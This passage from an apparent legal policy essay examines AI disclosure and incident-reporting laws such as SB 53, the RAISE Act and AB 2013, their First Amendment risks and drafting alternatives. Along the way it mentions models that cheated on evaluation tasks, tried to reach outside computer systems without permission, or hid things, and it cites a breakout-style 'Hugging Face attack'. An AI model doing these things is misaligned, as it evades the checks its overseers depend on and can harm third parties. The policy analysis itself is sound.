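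General law still applies to AI companies. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the company had misled the public about how unsafe its products were. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the attorney general called the attack "entirely foreseeable" given the company's poor security. OpenAI had disclosed the attack voluntarily, and state officials thought SB 53 did not cover it.

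Developers also know less than factory operators do about where their hazard ends up. Customers use models for purposes the developer never planned, and if the weights are public, anyone can modify them. Hochul's memo on signing the RAISE Act, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), addresses part of this problem by letting a developer describe the limits of its knowledge when it reports an incident involving a model that an unaffiliated third party has modified.

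Under that rule, a developer can pass on what a customer told it and admit what it doesn't know, much as a drug company passes on a doctor's account. A requirement to predict what customers will do is harder to defend. A catastrophic risk assessment has to consider whether some unknown person will try to make a weapon, and the Ninth Circuit distrusted climate figures that depended on the behaviour of suppliers and customers. California can answer that the assessment still concerns the developer's own product, while Scope 3 counted emissions from sources a company didn't own, such as other people's cattle.

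Some developers may argue that building a model is expression, because they choose what it learns and how it answers. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's curation of other people's posts as expressive, though Justice Barrett questioned in a concurrence whether that would hold if a company left the choices to AI. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined at that stage of the case to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

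Even if models are expressive, their makers must still follow ordinary regulations, just as newspapers must keep injury logs and file tax returns. SB 53, however, applies only to AI developers. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on ink and paper because it singled out the press. A developer could cite that case against SB 53 if it first persuaded a court that training a model resembles publishing.

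The expression argument is strongest where the state asks about a model's answers. A model helps with a biological weapon by providing information, so a report on that danger is partly a report on what the model tells people. SB 53 reduces the problem by excluding information that is already public in a similar form. It also doesn't require reporting on bias, hate speech or political slant, the subjects a court would be most likely to treat as editorial choices.

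### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

Only one of these questions is now before an appeals court, in a case about a different law, California's AB 2013. That law requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data on their websites. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers models released since 2022. It exempts models used solely for cybersecurity, for operating aircraft or for national defence, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site.

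xAI sued on 29 December 2025. It argued that the exemptions made the law content-based and that legislators had passed it partly out of concern about biased AI, a controversial subject. LawAI, a legal research institute, found the first argument weak because exempting models by their purpose is not obviously discrimination by content or viewpoint. On the second, it noted that AB 2013 asks about the sources and technical features of data and does not require any report on bias.

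In March 2026 the district court refused to suspend the law, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win and that the disclosures were probably commercial speech. xAI appealed and called the decision "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, 2026, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*). Attorney General Rob Bonta replied in July that the disclosures help consumers choose between AI models and are "classic commercial speech" (MLex, 2026, *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court*). The Ninth Circuit heard argument in November and does not appear to have ruled by early December.

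A ruling for California would help with one part of SB 53, the transparency report that developers publish with each new model. The report lists the model's intended uses, supported languages and any restrictions on use. It reads like a product description, and customers can use it to compare models.

It would help less with the confidential filings. A company's internal use of an unreleased model is not a sale, and no customer will read about it. Judge Nguyen's theory in the climate case, that investors need the information, doesn't apply either, because investors can't see these filings. Developers want confidentiality and security officials have good reasons to support it, but it removes both arguments that have persuaded the Ninth Circuit to treat a report as commercial speech.

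California would then need a court to take the approach Koh favoured but did not adopt in *Stolfi*, under which a report to an agency gets strict scrutiny only if it must state a political or ideological view. Otherwise, the state would have to show that its filing requirement survives strict scrutiny. No government interest is more compelling than preventing mass deaths, and the state cannot find out about an unreleased model on its own. But it would still have to explain why voluntary reports are not enough, since OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack without being legally required to. The obvious answer is that other companies might not disclose such attacks voluntarily.

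### Drafting AI duties more like the older ones

A legislature could require test results in one provision and the developer's conclusions about risk in another. The first provision would cover the number of runs, the conditions and the outcomes. If a court then blocked the second, the requirement to report results would survive, and SB 53 already has a severability clause that would help. A law that required only results would be safer from legal challenge, but the state would lose the interpretation of the people who know the model best and would need its own experts to work out what a result such as 9 runs in 43 means.

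The state could go further and prescribe the tests, as EPA prescribes the wind speed. Results would then be comparable between companies, and no one could accuse a developer of offering an opinion. But propane burns the same way every year, while a test of AI can become too easy within months, and developers could train their models to pass it. Singer and colleagues warn of an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act too early entrench ineffective policies and those that wait leave people exposed. An agency with the power to update the tests would reduce the danger, but a prescribed test would still find only the hazards its designers had thought of.

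The most useful change to incident reporting would be to list events that a developer can observe, such as a model gaining, or trying to gain, access to an outside computer system without permission. The developer would not have to decide whether its model was deceptive or whether catastrophic risk had increased. Both the AISI test and the Hugging Face attack would probably have been reportable. Arnold and Llerena would still require a report for deception or loss of control, but neither would be necessary for an incident to be reportable. The state would therefore still receive reports of cases in which a model hides something without attacking anyone.

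That change would give the state more information but also more noise. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, so a duty to report every attempt could make the important cases hard to find, as duplicate reports do at FDA. Excluding failed attempts would reduce the number of reports but might also exclude the AISI case. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services has defended the present threshold, saying that SB 53 is not meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident.

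California could copy FDA's no-admission clause and state that a report is not an admission that the model caused the harm or that the developer was careless. The drawback would be very small, because people injured by a model would lose a convenient piece of evidence but could still use the underlying facts in court. Developers might also report more readily.

New York's rule on modified models could apply to every use by a third party. A developer would have to forward the serious complaints it received but not investigate its customers' activities. This would limit the report to the company's own knowledge, which mattered to the Ninth Circuit in the climate case. The state would miss harms that nobody reported to the developer. Under-reporting is severe even for drugs, where doctors know what to look for, and the victim of a cyberattack may not know that an AI model was involved.

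Developers could also file their frameworks and model reports with an agency, which would publish them. Companies would then not have to deliver the state's chosen message on their own websites, a type of burden the Supreme Court criticised in *NIFLA*. Readers would lose little if the agency published everything promptly, but if it published only summaries, as California will do with incidents, outside experts could not check the details. Arnold and Llerena credit researchers who publicly analysed the Hugging Face attack, including employees of OpenAI and its competitors, with raising many of the important questions.

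The largest step would be to attach the reports to safety rules. Thallam (2026) argues in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* that the recent testing failures came from faulty test environments, which developers could have prevented by following years-old cybersecurity standards, and that Congress could plausibly create an incident-reporting system. If a state required those standards, a report on a breakout would serve the same purpose as a refinery's accident history, and a court could more easily treat the report as part of regulating dangerous work. But developers would have more reason to keep quiet, since a report could lead to an inspection or a fine. They might also test less, so the law would have to require a minimum amount of testing.
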